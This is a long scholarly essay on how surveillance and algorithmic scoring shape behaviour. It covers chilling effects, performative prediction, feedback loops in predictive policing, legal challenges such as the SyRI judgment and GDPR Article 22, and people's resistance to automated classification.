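Neither study's findings depend on readers expecting prosecution. Penney found no evidence that anyone had been punished for reading Wikipedia, and suggested that people feared being embarrassed or labeled deviant. He developed this into a general theory in a 2025 book, also called *Chilling Effects*. According to *Book review* (Chen, 2026), the older legal theory assumes that people censor themselves after weighing the benefit of speaking against the risk of a penalty. Penney argues that people rarely know the law well enough or reason carefully enough to do this, and that they instead conform to what they think is expected of them, much as passengers line up at a bus stop where no rule requires it.

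The book identifies four causes of a chilling effect: observation, uncertainty, personalization and power. Uncertainty matters most for the disagreement with Rouvroy, because Penney argues that people who don't know the rule can become more cautious and fall back on whatever seems normal and safe. In a 2026 interview quoted in Citizen Lab's *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship* (2026), he warned that fear of a permanent digital profile could cause a "profound chill" in how people live.

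The theory explains why people might avoid a harmless article, but the traffic data can't show whether it or the older theory is right. Traffic falls equally whether readers avoid "dirty bomb" because they fear the police or because they want to seem normal. Some experimental evidence also counts against the theory. Penney cites a 2013 experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert in which the risk of embarrassing exposure online did little to make people behave more alike. The researchers concluded that fears of conformity might be overstated, although their participants had partly chosen whether to accept the exposure.

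### Monitoring and ratings at work

Employers usually tell workers at least something about what they measure, and tie pay or disciplinary action to it. On average, this monitoring doesn't seem to make workers more productive, though it should if discipline works as its designers hoped. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled earlier studies in a meta-analysis and found a correlation of −0.01 between electronic monitoring and performance, effectively zero. The correlation with stress was 0.11, a real but small effect that accounts for about 1 per cent of the differences in stress between workers. Monitored workers were also slightly more likely to break rules or work badly on purpose.

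A second meta-analysis, by Ravid, White and colleagues (2022), covered 94 samples with 23,461 people and likewise found more stress among monitored workers and no evidence that they performed better. Workers had better attitudes where employers monitored openly and less invasively. These averages don't rule out conformity, because workers can conform to a measure without doing their jobs better. A call-centre worker who hurries customers off the phone to meet a time target, for example, may be doing the job worse.

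*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants generated ideas while either a person or an algorithm monitored them. Those monitored by the algorithm complained more and performed worse. The samples were small (157 and 117 people) and the sessions short, but the result is evidence against the assumption that an automated inspector is simply a more efficient human one. In another experiment, people who imagined working in a call centre objected less to an algorithm meant to help them improve than to one meant to evaluate them.

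The closest test of Rouvroy's claim comes from a platform for freelance workers. For *The Invisible Cage* (2021), Hatim Rahman spent more than three years interviewing freelancers and observing a platform that had replaced a rating system they understood with a secret formula. The freelancers knew that the score affected their chances of work but couldn't work out what raised it. Some experimented with ways to improve it, while others limited what they did on the platform for fear of damaging the score they had. Their choices varied with how much they relied on the platform for income and whether their score had recently fallen.

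Rouvroy is right that the freelancers could not conform to the formula, since they didn't know what it was. But they did not feel free of it. They guessed at what it rewarded and acted cautiously, rather than developing the trained habits of Foucault's soldiers. Interviews can't establish how common each response was. Freelancers who rely on a score to pay their rent also have much more reason to care about it than people an advertiser has profiled.

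### Exams under a webcam

Students who take exams under automated proctoring know they are being watched but can only partly guess the criteria. The software typically uses a student's webcam and microphone to detect unusual events, such as looking away from the screen, and flags them for a human to review. In *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams*, Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 students at American colleges and universities who had official disability accommodations and had taken exams under some form of online proctoring.

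Many disabled students feared that the system would mistake fidgeting or another effect of their disability for cheating. Worrying about how they looked distracted them from the exam, and the added strain could cause more of the behaviour they were afraid to show. One student said that "when you're being watched, you can't breathe". The students were trying to look innocent without knowing what the software would flag, so they were neither learning good conduct nor ignoring the norm.

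Twelve of the 16 found exams stressful anyway, and the study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much stress the software added. The study also didn't examine cheating. Kwapisz and colleagues describe the research on cheating as inconclusive, and say it is unclear whether proctoring systems prevent it by more than a placebo effect. Bentham intended the panopticon to work through a similar effect, with inmates behaving because they believed they might be watched.

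### Social credit in China

China has no single national score that rises and falls with each citizen's behaviour, despite the popular picture of social credit. The term "social credit" covers several separate things, including regulators' records on companies, national blacklists, local government pilots and, in some accounts, commercial schemes such as Alipay's Sesame Credit. The best-known blacklist names people who have failed to comply with court judgments, and can stop them from buying plane or high-speed train tickets.

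Some of the local pilots did score residents. In Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, people started with 1,000 points, gained some for activities such as volunteering and lost some for violations such as traffic offences. This is much closer to the points system of the Christian Schools than to the profiles Rouvroy describes, because officials set the values in advance and residents could find out what they were. The court blacklist is simpler still, because both the duty and the penalty are known.

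Genia Kostka (2019), in *China's social credit systems and public opinion*, surveyed 2,209 internet users and found that about 80 per cent approved of social credit. People can approve of a scheme without changing their behaviour, so this result does not show that the schemes work, though it is sometimes taken as evidence that they do. Some respondents may also have hesitated to criticize the government. To measure conformity, researchers would need to compare what people did in similar towns with and without a pilot, and separate the effect of the points from that of the policing and publicity that came with them.

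Chen reports that Penney's book treats China's AI surveillance and automated law enforcement as a warning of what technological control could become. Penney and the security expert Bruce Schneier extended this warning in a July 2026 article for *The Guardian*. *La surveillance ou le progrès social* (Guillaud, 2026) summarizes their fear that AI will connect records of people's movements, contacts and spending and enforce every rule the way a speed camera enforces a speed limit. Same-sex relationships and cannabis became acceptable partly because people broke the rules first, and Penney and Schneier think fear of detection could prevent such changes. Rouvroy also wants to protect the possibility of disobedience, but she expects institutions to remove the opportunity to disobey, while Penney and Schneier expect people to become too afraid to do it. The evidence from 2013 gives their forecast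 only modest support.

### Under what conditions do people conform?

Knowing about a system makes conformity possible but doesn't guarantee it. Even after the disclosures of 2013, most people seem to have changed little.

People may conform to a norm they have only guessed, if the guess seems plausible. Some Wikipedia readers probably avoided articles about bombs without any evidence that the NSA cared who read them. Rouvroy may therefore be wrong to assume that people must know the real norm to conform to one. Guessing can also make people avoid more than the system would ever have penalized.

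People have a stronger reason to try to conform when they face a penalty. Freelancers with rent to pay worked hard to understand their scores, whereas the Wikipedia study suggests that people respond less when no specific punishment is threatened. The workplace research shows that threats may also make people resentful or lead them to focus on improving the measured result. None of these studies varied knowledge, clarity and penalty separately, so their relative importance is still unknown.

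Rouvroy's prediction is almost certainly correct where none of the conditions holds, as with the Rotterdam welfare recipients who didn't know about the fraud score.

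## Can a prediction change the people it describes?

The welfare recipients in Rotterdam could not adjust to a score they had never heard of, but officials acted on it, so it could still change their lives. If the city cut a woman's benefit after an investigation, she might well fall behind on her bills, and trouble paying bills raised the score. Foucault's claim that power produces the individuals it examines covers effects like this as well as the self-correction that Bentham hoped for. The philosopher Ian Hacking and, more recently, a group of machine-learning researchers have given more precise accounts of how describing people can change them.

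### Making up people

In *Making Up People*, a 2006 essay in the London Review of Books, Hacking argues that people change in response to being classified, and the experts who classified them then have to revise what they believed about them. He calls this the looping effect. Sometimes the process creates a kind of person who, in a certain sense, did not exist before, which he calls "making up people". He had been developing the idea since a 1983 talk at Stanford, as he notes in a British Academy lecture (Hacking, 2007).

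Hacking's main example is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it in unhappy patients, who at first showed two or three personalities each. Within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists added the larger numbers to the standard symptoms, and therapists tried to draw out more personalities. They also decided that sexual abuse in early childhood was the cause, and patients then recovered memories of it. In 1986 Hacking wrote that there could never be bars for "splits" as there were gay bars, but in 1991 he went to one.

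Hacking considers it pointless to argue over whether there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985. Believers in the diagnosis say that the condition always existed, and sceptics say that it never did. He thinks both sides can accept a more modest claim, that in 1955 this "was not a way to be a person", meaning that nobody experienced themselves in this way or dealt with family and employers on that basis. He says the same of high-functioning autism, although he has no doubt that people with those traits existed before 1950.

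He also mentions a rival view, that treatments, not ideas, change people. Multiple personality can't show which view is right, because the same therapists supplied both the idea and the treatment. They told patients what was wrong with them and then spent hours eliciting further personalities. The difference matters for scoring systems because a score can lead officials to treat someone differently without giving that person any new idea about who they are.

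### A model that changes its own data

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps. Suppose a party would win 40 per cent of the vote if a poll forecast 0 per cent and 60 per cent if it forecast 100 per cent, with support rising evenly in between. A published forecast of 50 per cent would then come true.

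Machine learning researchers largely ignored this possibility until Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) built it into the standard theory in *Performative Prediction*. Supervised learning normally assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution, D. *Performative Prediction* replaces D with D(θ), where θ (theta) stands for the numbers that define a model and D(θ) is the distribution of people's features and outcomes once an institution uses that model. A prediction is performative if using it changes this distribution.

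They call a model performatively stable if no other model would fit the resulting data better:

θ* = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ), for people z drawn from D(θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is about one person. When an institution retrains a stable model on data the model helped create, it gets the same model back.

A coin-tossing example in the paper can be restated in terms of loans. Suppose that when a bank charges everyone the same interest, 70 per cent of renters and 30 per cent of homeowners default. These rates are unrealistically high, but they keep the arithmetic simple. The bank fits a model to these figures and sets interest by predicted risk. For every 10 points that a forecast is above or below 50 per cent, the change in interest moves the true default rate 2 points in the same direction from its original level. Renters now default at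 74 per cent and homeowners at 26. The bank retrains the model and adjusts its interest rates, and the default rates become 74.8 and 25.2 per cent. After a few more rounds, the default rates settle at 75 and 25 per cent.

The model is now stable, and its forecasts match outcomes exactly. An auditor who compared the two would find nothing wrong, even though the gap between renters and homeowners has grown from 40 points to 50.

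A stable forecast is not necessarily the best one, even for the bank. By the usual squared-error measure, the bank would do slightly better to exaggerate and forecast 83 per cent for renters and 17 for homeowners, because the true rates would then be about 77 and 23, and outcomes nearer to certainty are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, use this point to distinguish learning, which means finding patterns in people's present behaviour, from steering, which means pushing people towards behaviour that suits the model.

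### When does retraining settle down?

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Epsilon (ε), the population's sensitivity, is the most the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. Beta (β) limits how much a shift in the data can alter the correction that training makes. Gamma (γ) measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and a larger gamma means the data determine the best model more precisely. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is 0.2, β is 2 and γ is 1, a distance of 10 shrinks to at most 4 after one round and 1.6 after two. If ε is 0.6 instead, the multiplier is 1.2 and the distance is no longer guaranteed to shrink. Some systems with a multiplier above 1 still settle, but Perdomo and colleagues constructed others that never do.

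The theorem excludes many of the systems people most want to understand, because they use cut-offs, which make the population respond in jumps. For example, suppose a hospital treats patients only if their predicted risk of a complication is above 50 per cent. The treatment always works, and every untreated patient has the complication. If the model forecasts a low risk for everyone, the hospital treats nobody, everyone falls ill, and the retrained model forecasts a high risk. The hospital then treats everyone, nobody falls ill, the next model forecasts a low risk, and the cycle repeats for ever. Rotterdam and Amsterdam both used cut-offs, so the 2020 guarantee would not have applied to either.

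In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove that an institution can always reach stability without this restriction if it chooses at random among several models. They also report a result by Anagnostides and colleagues that explains why randomness helps. When the population responds too strongly for the 2020 condition to hold, finding a single stable model is in general as hard as a class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

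In the hospital, the random solution would switch between a forecast just below 50 per cent and one just above it. The system would be stable, and in hindsight no single forecast would have fitted the data better, but half the patients would have a complication that the hospital knew how to prevent.

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), a second paper by the same two researchers, calls the early assumptions that predictions influence people only weakly "patently false in practice". Its method greatly reduces the number of models an institution must try out on the public, an important gain because even a large platform may manage only a few dozen releases a year. The method still needs more trials as a model's parameters increase, so it suits a scorecard with twenty parameters much better than a neural network with millions.

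*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to the search for equilibrium altogether. It treats performativity as the normal condition of applied machine learning, which institutions should keep responding to, rather than a technical fault to remove. The hospital example supports this objection, because managers should be asking which patients to treat, and a stable forecast doesn't answer that question.

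### Changing one's features to pass

The borrowers in the loan example only repay or default. In strategic classification, which Perdomo and colleagues treat as a special case of performative prediction, people change their own features, which a model uses to classify them. The institution first chooses a classifier. Each person then weighs the benefit of a better result against the burden of changing their features, and makes the changes, if any, that leave them best off.

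Suppose a bank lends to anyone who scores at least 600. A loan is worth €500 to an applicant, and raising her score, for instance by closing unused credit cards, costs her €20 per point in money and trouble. Only applicants less than 25 points short will make up the difference. If closing cards makes nobody more likely to repay, the bank can cancel the effect by raising the cut-off to 625. But an applicant who scored 605 without any effort must now spend €400 to get a loan she already qualified for. Researchers who study strategic classification call such costs a social burden. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner warn that the usual assumptions about rational applicants lead to rules that impose a greater social burden than a broad class of alternative assumptions would.

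This looks like discipline, since people correct themselves to meet a known standard. But Foucault's soldiers became better at handling a rifle, while the applicant who closes her cards only looks more creditworthy. If she had paid off a debt instead, her actual chance of default might have fallen too. The mathematics can represent both responses, but someone has to specify in advance which changes affect the actual chance of default.

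The standard model also assumes that everyone knows the classifier and calculates perfectly, but the freelancers in Rahman's study had to guess at a secret formula. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that stable points can vanish if even a small share of people don't respond strategically. Perdomo and colleagues ran a simulation with real credit records, but they used a formula to generate the applicants' reactions, so the simulation tested the retraining and not how people actually respond.

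### Policing where the records are

Feedback can also change the records without changing the people. In a hypothetical city, Northside and Southside have equal amounts of crime, but the police happen to have recorded 11 incidents in Northside and 10 in Southside. Every day they patrol the district with more recorded incidents and record one more there. After 30 days the totals are 41 and 10, and Northside's share of recorded incidents has risen from 52 to 80 per cent, although the residents' behaviour has not changed.

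Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed a less crude version, in which an officer chooses a district at random each day, with odds proportional to the districts' records. They compared this to drawing a coloured ball from an urn to pick the district, then adding another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime there. If the two districts have equal crime, each one's long-run share of the records depends on luck and the starting records, not on the true crime rates. Starting from 11 records to 10, Northside's share would average 52 per cent across many such cities, but it could easily be 40 per cent in one city and 65 per cent in another.

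Small real differences have a more drastic effect. If an officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to one district and 11 per cent of visits to the other, all the patrols eventually go to the second district. Calls from residents reduce the distortion, because people can report crimes regardless of where the police are. Ensign and colleagues found that calls can't remove it entirely unless someone also corrects the software's input data.

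These results come from a model. Ensign and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Lum and Isaac, who applied PredPol's algorithm to drug crime in Oakland and found that it kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods. That study was also a simulation, using a synthetic population of drug users. The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, there will be less to record in the district they visit, and the loop will partly correct itself.

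*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) divides feedback loops into five kinds and checks this classification against 27 earlier papers. The classification is useful because it separates loops that affect which cases enter the data, as in policing, from loops that affect people's features, as in strategic classification. Performative prediction represents both as changes in D(θ). The original framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but police records accumulate. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) uses a version with memory, in which tomorrow's data depend on today's data as well as on the model.

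### How far can a firm move people?

A traffic app can fill an empty road if it has millions of users, but not if it has only a hundred. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes a measure of this influence. A firm's performative power is the largest shift from current behaviour, averaged across people, that it could cause by changing its algorithm. If a video site could make any one of three changes, which would shift daily viewing by an average of 2, 5 and 12 minutes per person, its power over viewing time is 12 minutes.

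An investigator can estimate a firm's performative power without defining its market or knowing what the firm wants. In a simple theoretical model, Hardt and colleagues found that a monopoly has the most performative power, especially if it can personalize its decisions, and that a firm has less when users have other options. Two firms with perfectly interchangeable services have none, because users can leave without losing anything, but few real services are that interchangeable.

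In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how the arrangement of online search results changes what people click. They wrote a browser extension that randomly reordered the results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes, before the page appeared. Between September 2023 and January 2024 they collected 56,971 clicks from 85 participants, almost all on Google. The top result normally received 43 per cent of clicks. It received 24 per cent when the extension moved it down one place, and when it was moved down two places it received 63 per cent fewer clicks than usual.

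The largest effect came from combining the changes. In the roughly 3 per cent of cases where Google displayed a shopping box, moving the top result down one place and showing advertisements and boxes above it reduced its clicks by 66 per cent compared with a page that had neither. The European Commission had fined Google in 2017 for a similar combination, demoting rival shopping services while promoting its own. Using invented but plausible figures for the share of a rival's traffic that comes through search, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues calculated that Google could redirect about 30 per cent of the rival's traffic.

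The extension assigned the arrangements at random while people searched as usual, so this is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the 2013 traffic studies. But the researchers recruited the participants personally, and the clicks date from before Google began putting AI-written summaries above many results.

The experiment comes close to measuring what Foucault meant by governing, which he defined in 1982 as structuring other people's possible actions. Participants were free to click on the second result, but many didn't. However, the size of a change in clicks is a poor measure of how much it matters to anyone. A small shift in who gets a mortgage may do more harm than a large shift in who visits a shopping site. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) therefore proposes that practitioners rate a system by the severity of its effects as well as their strength.

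### Can the world still prove a prediction wrong?

Rouvroy's idea of "backward performativity" is that acting on a predicted future changes the present until it seems to confirm the prediction. She makes a similar point in the abstract of a talk, *Contestability in the Big Data era*, where she calls predictive profiles "immune from any kind of confrontation with the physical world".

The formal work shows when this is true. At a stable point, the data never give an institution a reason to doubt its model, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers. The bank's data, for example, give it no reason to doubt its forecasts for renters. Similarly, in the search experiment, whichever result appeared first usually got the most clicks, so several different rankings would have looked right in hindsight. But Google's top choice got more clicks in first place than the other results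 did there, so the clicks also partly reflected what people wanted.

Other predictions defeat themselves. Drivers who hear that a road is empty may fill it. If software predicts that a pupil will drop out, and she graduates because the school used the prediction to help her, the prediction was wrong because it was used. The hospital's model fails after every round of retraining, which is a very direct confrontation with the physical world.

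The sociologist Donald MacKenzie calls performativity "effective" if using a model changes behaviour, and "Barnesian" if it makes the world more like the model. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* adopts this distinction. Rouvroy's idea requires the Barnesian kind. The evidence supports effective performativity in many systems and the Barnesian kind in some of them, so she has described a real danger but not a general property of prediction.

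Even a stable model can be challenged by experiment. If the bank charged a random sample of renters the standard rate, it would find that 70 per cent of them defaulted instead of 75. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that institutions need to record their predictions, and that randomizing some of them makes the effect much easier to identify. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) develops tests for cases like this, in which the outcome depends on both a person's features and the prediction they received. But a bank whose forecasts are already accurate has little reason to pay for such an experiment, and in practice this lack of incentive may protect a profile almost as well as the immunity Rouvroy describes.

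### What the equations leave out

Performative prediction illustrates one part of Foucault's claim better than his own examples do. It shows how an institution can help produce the differences it measures without intending to and without the people concerned knowing. Hacking's patients had to hear about multiple personality, from a therapist or a talk show, before it could become a way to be a person, whereas the renters only have to receive a higher bill for the prediction to affect them. This fits Rouvroy's description of a government "without subject" quite well, because the mathematics doesn't require anyone to address the borrowers or change how they see themselves.

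For the same reason, the theory can't describe subjectivation. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that their framework doesn't adequately capture Hacking's looping effect. Suppose a bank refuses two women who want to open shops, and neither opens one. One thinks the bank made a mistake. The other concludes she is bad with money, stops looking at her accounts and never applies for credit again. They are identical in the bank's data, at least at first, and a researcher would have to talk to them to find the difference. If the bank later adopts a fairer model, only the woman who blamed the bank is likely to come back.

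The equations also keep the categories fixed, so "default" means the same thing in every round of retraining, however much the borrowers change. In Hacking's account the category itself changes, and not only in psychiatry. He points out that schools use official criteria to decide which children need special services, and that these criteria help to define what it is to be autistic. A model trained on one decade's diagnoses could still predict those diagnoses accurately after doctors, parents and the children had come to mean something else by "autistic".

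## How can people contest or resist automated classification?

Foucault thought that power always meets resistance, because he defined a power relation as one that requires people who could act otherwise. In the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), he describes resistance as many separate acts, some planned and others spontaneous, some violent and others quick to compromise. He denies that resistance has a single source or comes from people outside power.

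One of Foucault's examples is the nineteenth-century classification of homosexuality. Psychiatrists and lawyers sorted it into species and subspecies, which made it easier to control. But the categories also gave people a shared name, and some of them used the doctors' own vocabulary to argue that their desires were natural. Foucault calls this a "reverse" discourse. It depended on people knowing which category the doctors had put them in, and Rotterdam's welfare recipients did not know theirs.

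### Refusing to be governed in this way

In his lecture of 1 March 1978, Foucault chose the term "counter-conduct" for resistance to the kind of power that directs how people live. He meant a struggle against the procedures for conducting others. His main cases were medieval Christian movements whose members wanted different leaders, a different route to salvation or the freedom to direct themselves. He found "revolt" too strong for some of these movements and "disobedience" too weak, and he rejected "dissidence" partly because it turns people into heroes.

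Military desertion is one of Foucault's examples of counter-conduct. Desertion was common in the armies of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when soldiering was for most men an occupation they could try to leave. Once states treated soldiering as every good citizen's duty, refusing to serve also meant rejecting that idea of a good citizen. Foucault also cites people's refusal of vaccination, a way of resisting the kind of population-wide calculation he had described a few weeks earlier in his smallpox lecture. Counter-conduct is not always admirable, since an unvaccinated person can infect others.

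In *The Subject and Power*, Foucault recommends studying power by starting with the resistance to it. For example, Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients objected to how much data the city wanted to process. The council was refusing a particular way of being checked, which is a mild form of counter-conduct.

### Can anyone disobey a profile?

In *Rendre la révolte impossible* ("making revolt impossible"), Berns (2013) argues that profiling removes a starting point for revolt, which is knowing what one is expected to do. A deserter, for example, knows that the army expects him to serve. Legislators assume that people can break laws, so they debate them, publish them in advance and provide for penalties and trials. An algorithmic norm, in his account, keeps changing, so nobody can put it into words. If someone departs from it, the software uses the departure to revise it. People can't easily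 refuse to supply the data either, because they leave it behind in daily life.

Berns describes an extreme kind of system. Amsterdam's fixed threshold, by contrast, was a norm that anyone could have stated and disputed. He also concedes that he discusses the commercial and political interests behind such norms only briefly, and opponents can argue with the people who hold those interests. He is more convincing about the individual applicant, who can't decide to disobey a score.

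Rouvroy responds to the same problem by defending what people usually dislike about courts, which is that they are slow, inefficient and act only after the event. A hearing interrupts the process. The person has to appear, say what happened and give reasons, and everyone present can see the rule and argue about it. Suppose an investigator finds a man's razor in a mother's bathroom and accuses her of hiding a partner. At a hearing, she can correct the facts by explaining that the razor belongs to a friend who stays two nights a week. She can also dispute the category by arguing that two nights a week doesn't amount to living together.

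Rouvroy thinks that tools for making profiling transparent do not give people a time or place to object, even if everyone can see everything. She also thinks that data protection law relies too heavily on individuals' control over their own data. She would rather protect the occasions on which people answer one another, including those in theatres and laboratories as well as courts.

She says little about the harm delay causes. A family whose benefit has stopped can't wait a year for a judge. Delay protects people only if the institution also has to wait before it acts.

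### The SyRI judgment

The Dutch government used SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, to combine records from different agencies and identify people who might be committing benefit, tax or employment fraud. The rules allowed 17 categories of data, including debts, housing and education, and the authorities used the system in poorer neighbourhoods. Several civil-rights organizations, joined by the trade union federation FNV, sued the state. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

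The judges accepted that a state may use new technology against fraud, but the government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, and it did not notify people when the system produced a risk report on them. Neither these people nor the court could check how the system had reached its results. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

The case forced officials to defend a classification in public, as Rouvroy would want. But the successful claimants were organizations arguing about a statute, so no one had to give an account of their own life. The judgment also covered only one system. Rotterdam went on ranking welfare recipients with its own model until 2021, and in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed an inter-agency data-sharing law that critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

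### What must a scorer explain?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An institution may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the outcome, guarantees that make up much of what Rouvroy feared losing.

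The word "solely" leaves a large loophole, because an institution can have a human sign off on the decision and describe the score as advice. Courts have narrowed this loophole. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers was little more than symbolic.

The EU Court of Justice went further on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no effective remedy, because the bureau hadn't refused the loan and the lender couldn't explain the score. A bureau whose scores are used this way therefore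 needs one of the legal grounds in Article 22 and must provide the associated safeguards.

On 27 February 2025 the same court ruled on what such a company has to explain. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the company must describe, in a form the customer can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. The company cannot meet this requirement by sending a complicated formula, but it may be able to do so by saying how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

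Maria, the electrician whose bank refused her a loan, might use this ruling to learn that the bank would have accepted her if she had entered €3,000 as her monthly salary instead of €900. She could then explain that her income varies and send a year's accounts. The ruling would help her less if the bank accepted only the top tenth of applicants, because her result would then also depend on other applicants' data. Even if she corrected the figure, the bank could keep its rule that people with irregular incomes are bad risks.

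It is less clear how much these rulings would help someone whom a city selects for a fraud investigation. A court would first have to decide whether the selection itself, and not just a later cut in benefits, affects the person significantly enough for the rulings to apply.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its ban on social scoring has applied since 2 February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, but only if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to the behaviour, or in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. The ban applies to companies as well as governments, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

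This leaves ordinary credit scoring lawful. Rotterdam's model would have been a harder case. The city used welfare records for a welfare purpose, which counts in its favour, but it is hard to see what behaviour would justify a home visit prompted partly by the end of a long relationship.

Article 86 of the Act adds a right to an explanation of significant decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those used for public benefits, credit and recruitment. The organization that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right applies even when a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. It doesn't entitle people to have the decision changed.

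Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the main rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as these. The delay covers the provisions that define a high-risk system. Article 86 depends on that definition, so people may find the right difficult to use before then. The postponement does not affect the ban on social scoring.

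Van Den Meerssche and Gordon (2023), in *The Contemporary Values of Operadiction Regimes*, call efforts like these "codification", because they carry values that lawyers already hold, such as due process, into new systems. The other common response is "decoding", which exposes the often discriminatory values already in a system. They see merit in both, but point out that each judges the system by outside standards, while the system also produces its own idea of what is normal. A percentile cut-off does this, for example. Still, Amsterdam stopped its model because it could not show that the model met an outside standard, so such standards can work if someone measures the results.

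### Tactics outside the law

People can also deliberately add misleading information to frustrate surveillance, which Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum call obfuscation in their 2015 book *Obfuscation*. For example, the browser extension TrackMeNot hides a user's real searches among random ones. The user doesn't need to know anything about the profile, which seems to answer Berns. But Sai Teja Peddinti and Nitesh Saxena showed in 2010 that a search engine with a short history of someone's earlier searches could use standard machine-learning tools to pick out many of the real searches. Obfuscation is also a poor option for anyone applying for welfare or a loan, because giving false information there may be a crime.

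Groups have more influence over a model than individuals do. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Moritz Hardt, Eric Mazumdar and colleagues trained a language model to identify skills from freelancers' CVs, and altered some of the CVs as a coordinated group might. Altering a very small share of the CVs was enough to control how the model classified others with the same alteration. The researchers made the changes themselves, so the experiment shows what a group could do if it managed to organize.

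Some ride-hailing drivers have resisted automated pricing on a small scale. In 2019 the TV station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, were turning off their apps together just before flights landed. The apps detected a shortage of drivers and raised fares, and the drivers then turned the apps back on. They understood the pricing rule well enough to exploit it, but they hadn't changed it, so they had to do the same thing for the next set of flights.

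Italian unions challenged the rule Deliveroo used to rank riders, without having to find a particular rider who had lost work. The ranking depended partly on whether riders turned up for the shifts they had booked, and riders with higher rankings could book shifts earlier. On 31 December 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that this was discriminatory because the system treated a rider who was on strike or ill like any other absentee. An EU directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, gives workers' representatives rights to information about automated management systems.

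School leavers in England achieved the clearest success. After the government cancelled exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, the exam regulator used an algorithm that adjusted teachers' assessments according to factors including each school's past results. It lowered nearly 40 per cent of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed. Pupils received their results on 13 August and protested in the streets, and on 17 August the government went back to the teachers' grades. Collective protest was possible here, despite Rouvroy and Berns's prediction, because the pupils, unlike people with a fraud score, all learned the outcome on the same day, knew that an algorithm had affected it and could compare it with what their teachers expected.

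Public audits can provide evidence for contesting automated classification. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. It misclassified between 21 and 35 per cent of darker-skinned women, depending on the company. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the three companies' error rates for this group had fallen to between 1.5 and 17 per cent. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not tested, had error rates of 31 and 22.5 per cent. The comparison suggests that publicity helped reduce the errors, although the companies may have differed in other ways. Greater accuracy doesn't help someone who doesn't want a camera to classify them at all.

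### Individual rights and group harms

Amsterdam's first model wrongly flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants than of Dutch ones. As in Rotterdam, no applicant could have discovered this from an explanation of her own score. An applicant who did suspect it might have lost too little to justify a lawsuit. These obstacles are the most persuasive part of Rouvroy's objection to individual data rights. Organizations can still take legal action, as they did in the SyRI and Deliveroo cases.

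Understanding a rule also doesn't give people the power to change it. Amsterdam's benefit recipients knew far more about Smart Check than most people know about the systems that score them. But only the city could end the project, and it did so more than a year after they asked it to.

### AI resignation

People may also understand a technology well and conclude that objecting is pointless. Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2026), in *When the Future Feels Foreclosed*, call this "AI resignation", a sense among young people that AI is inevitable and that they have little power over the future it will bring. They developed the idea from workshops with German school students aged 15 to 18.

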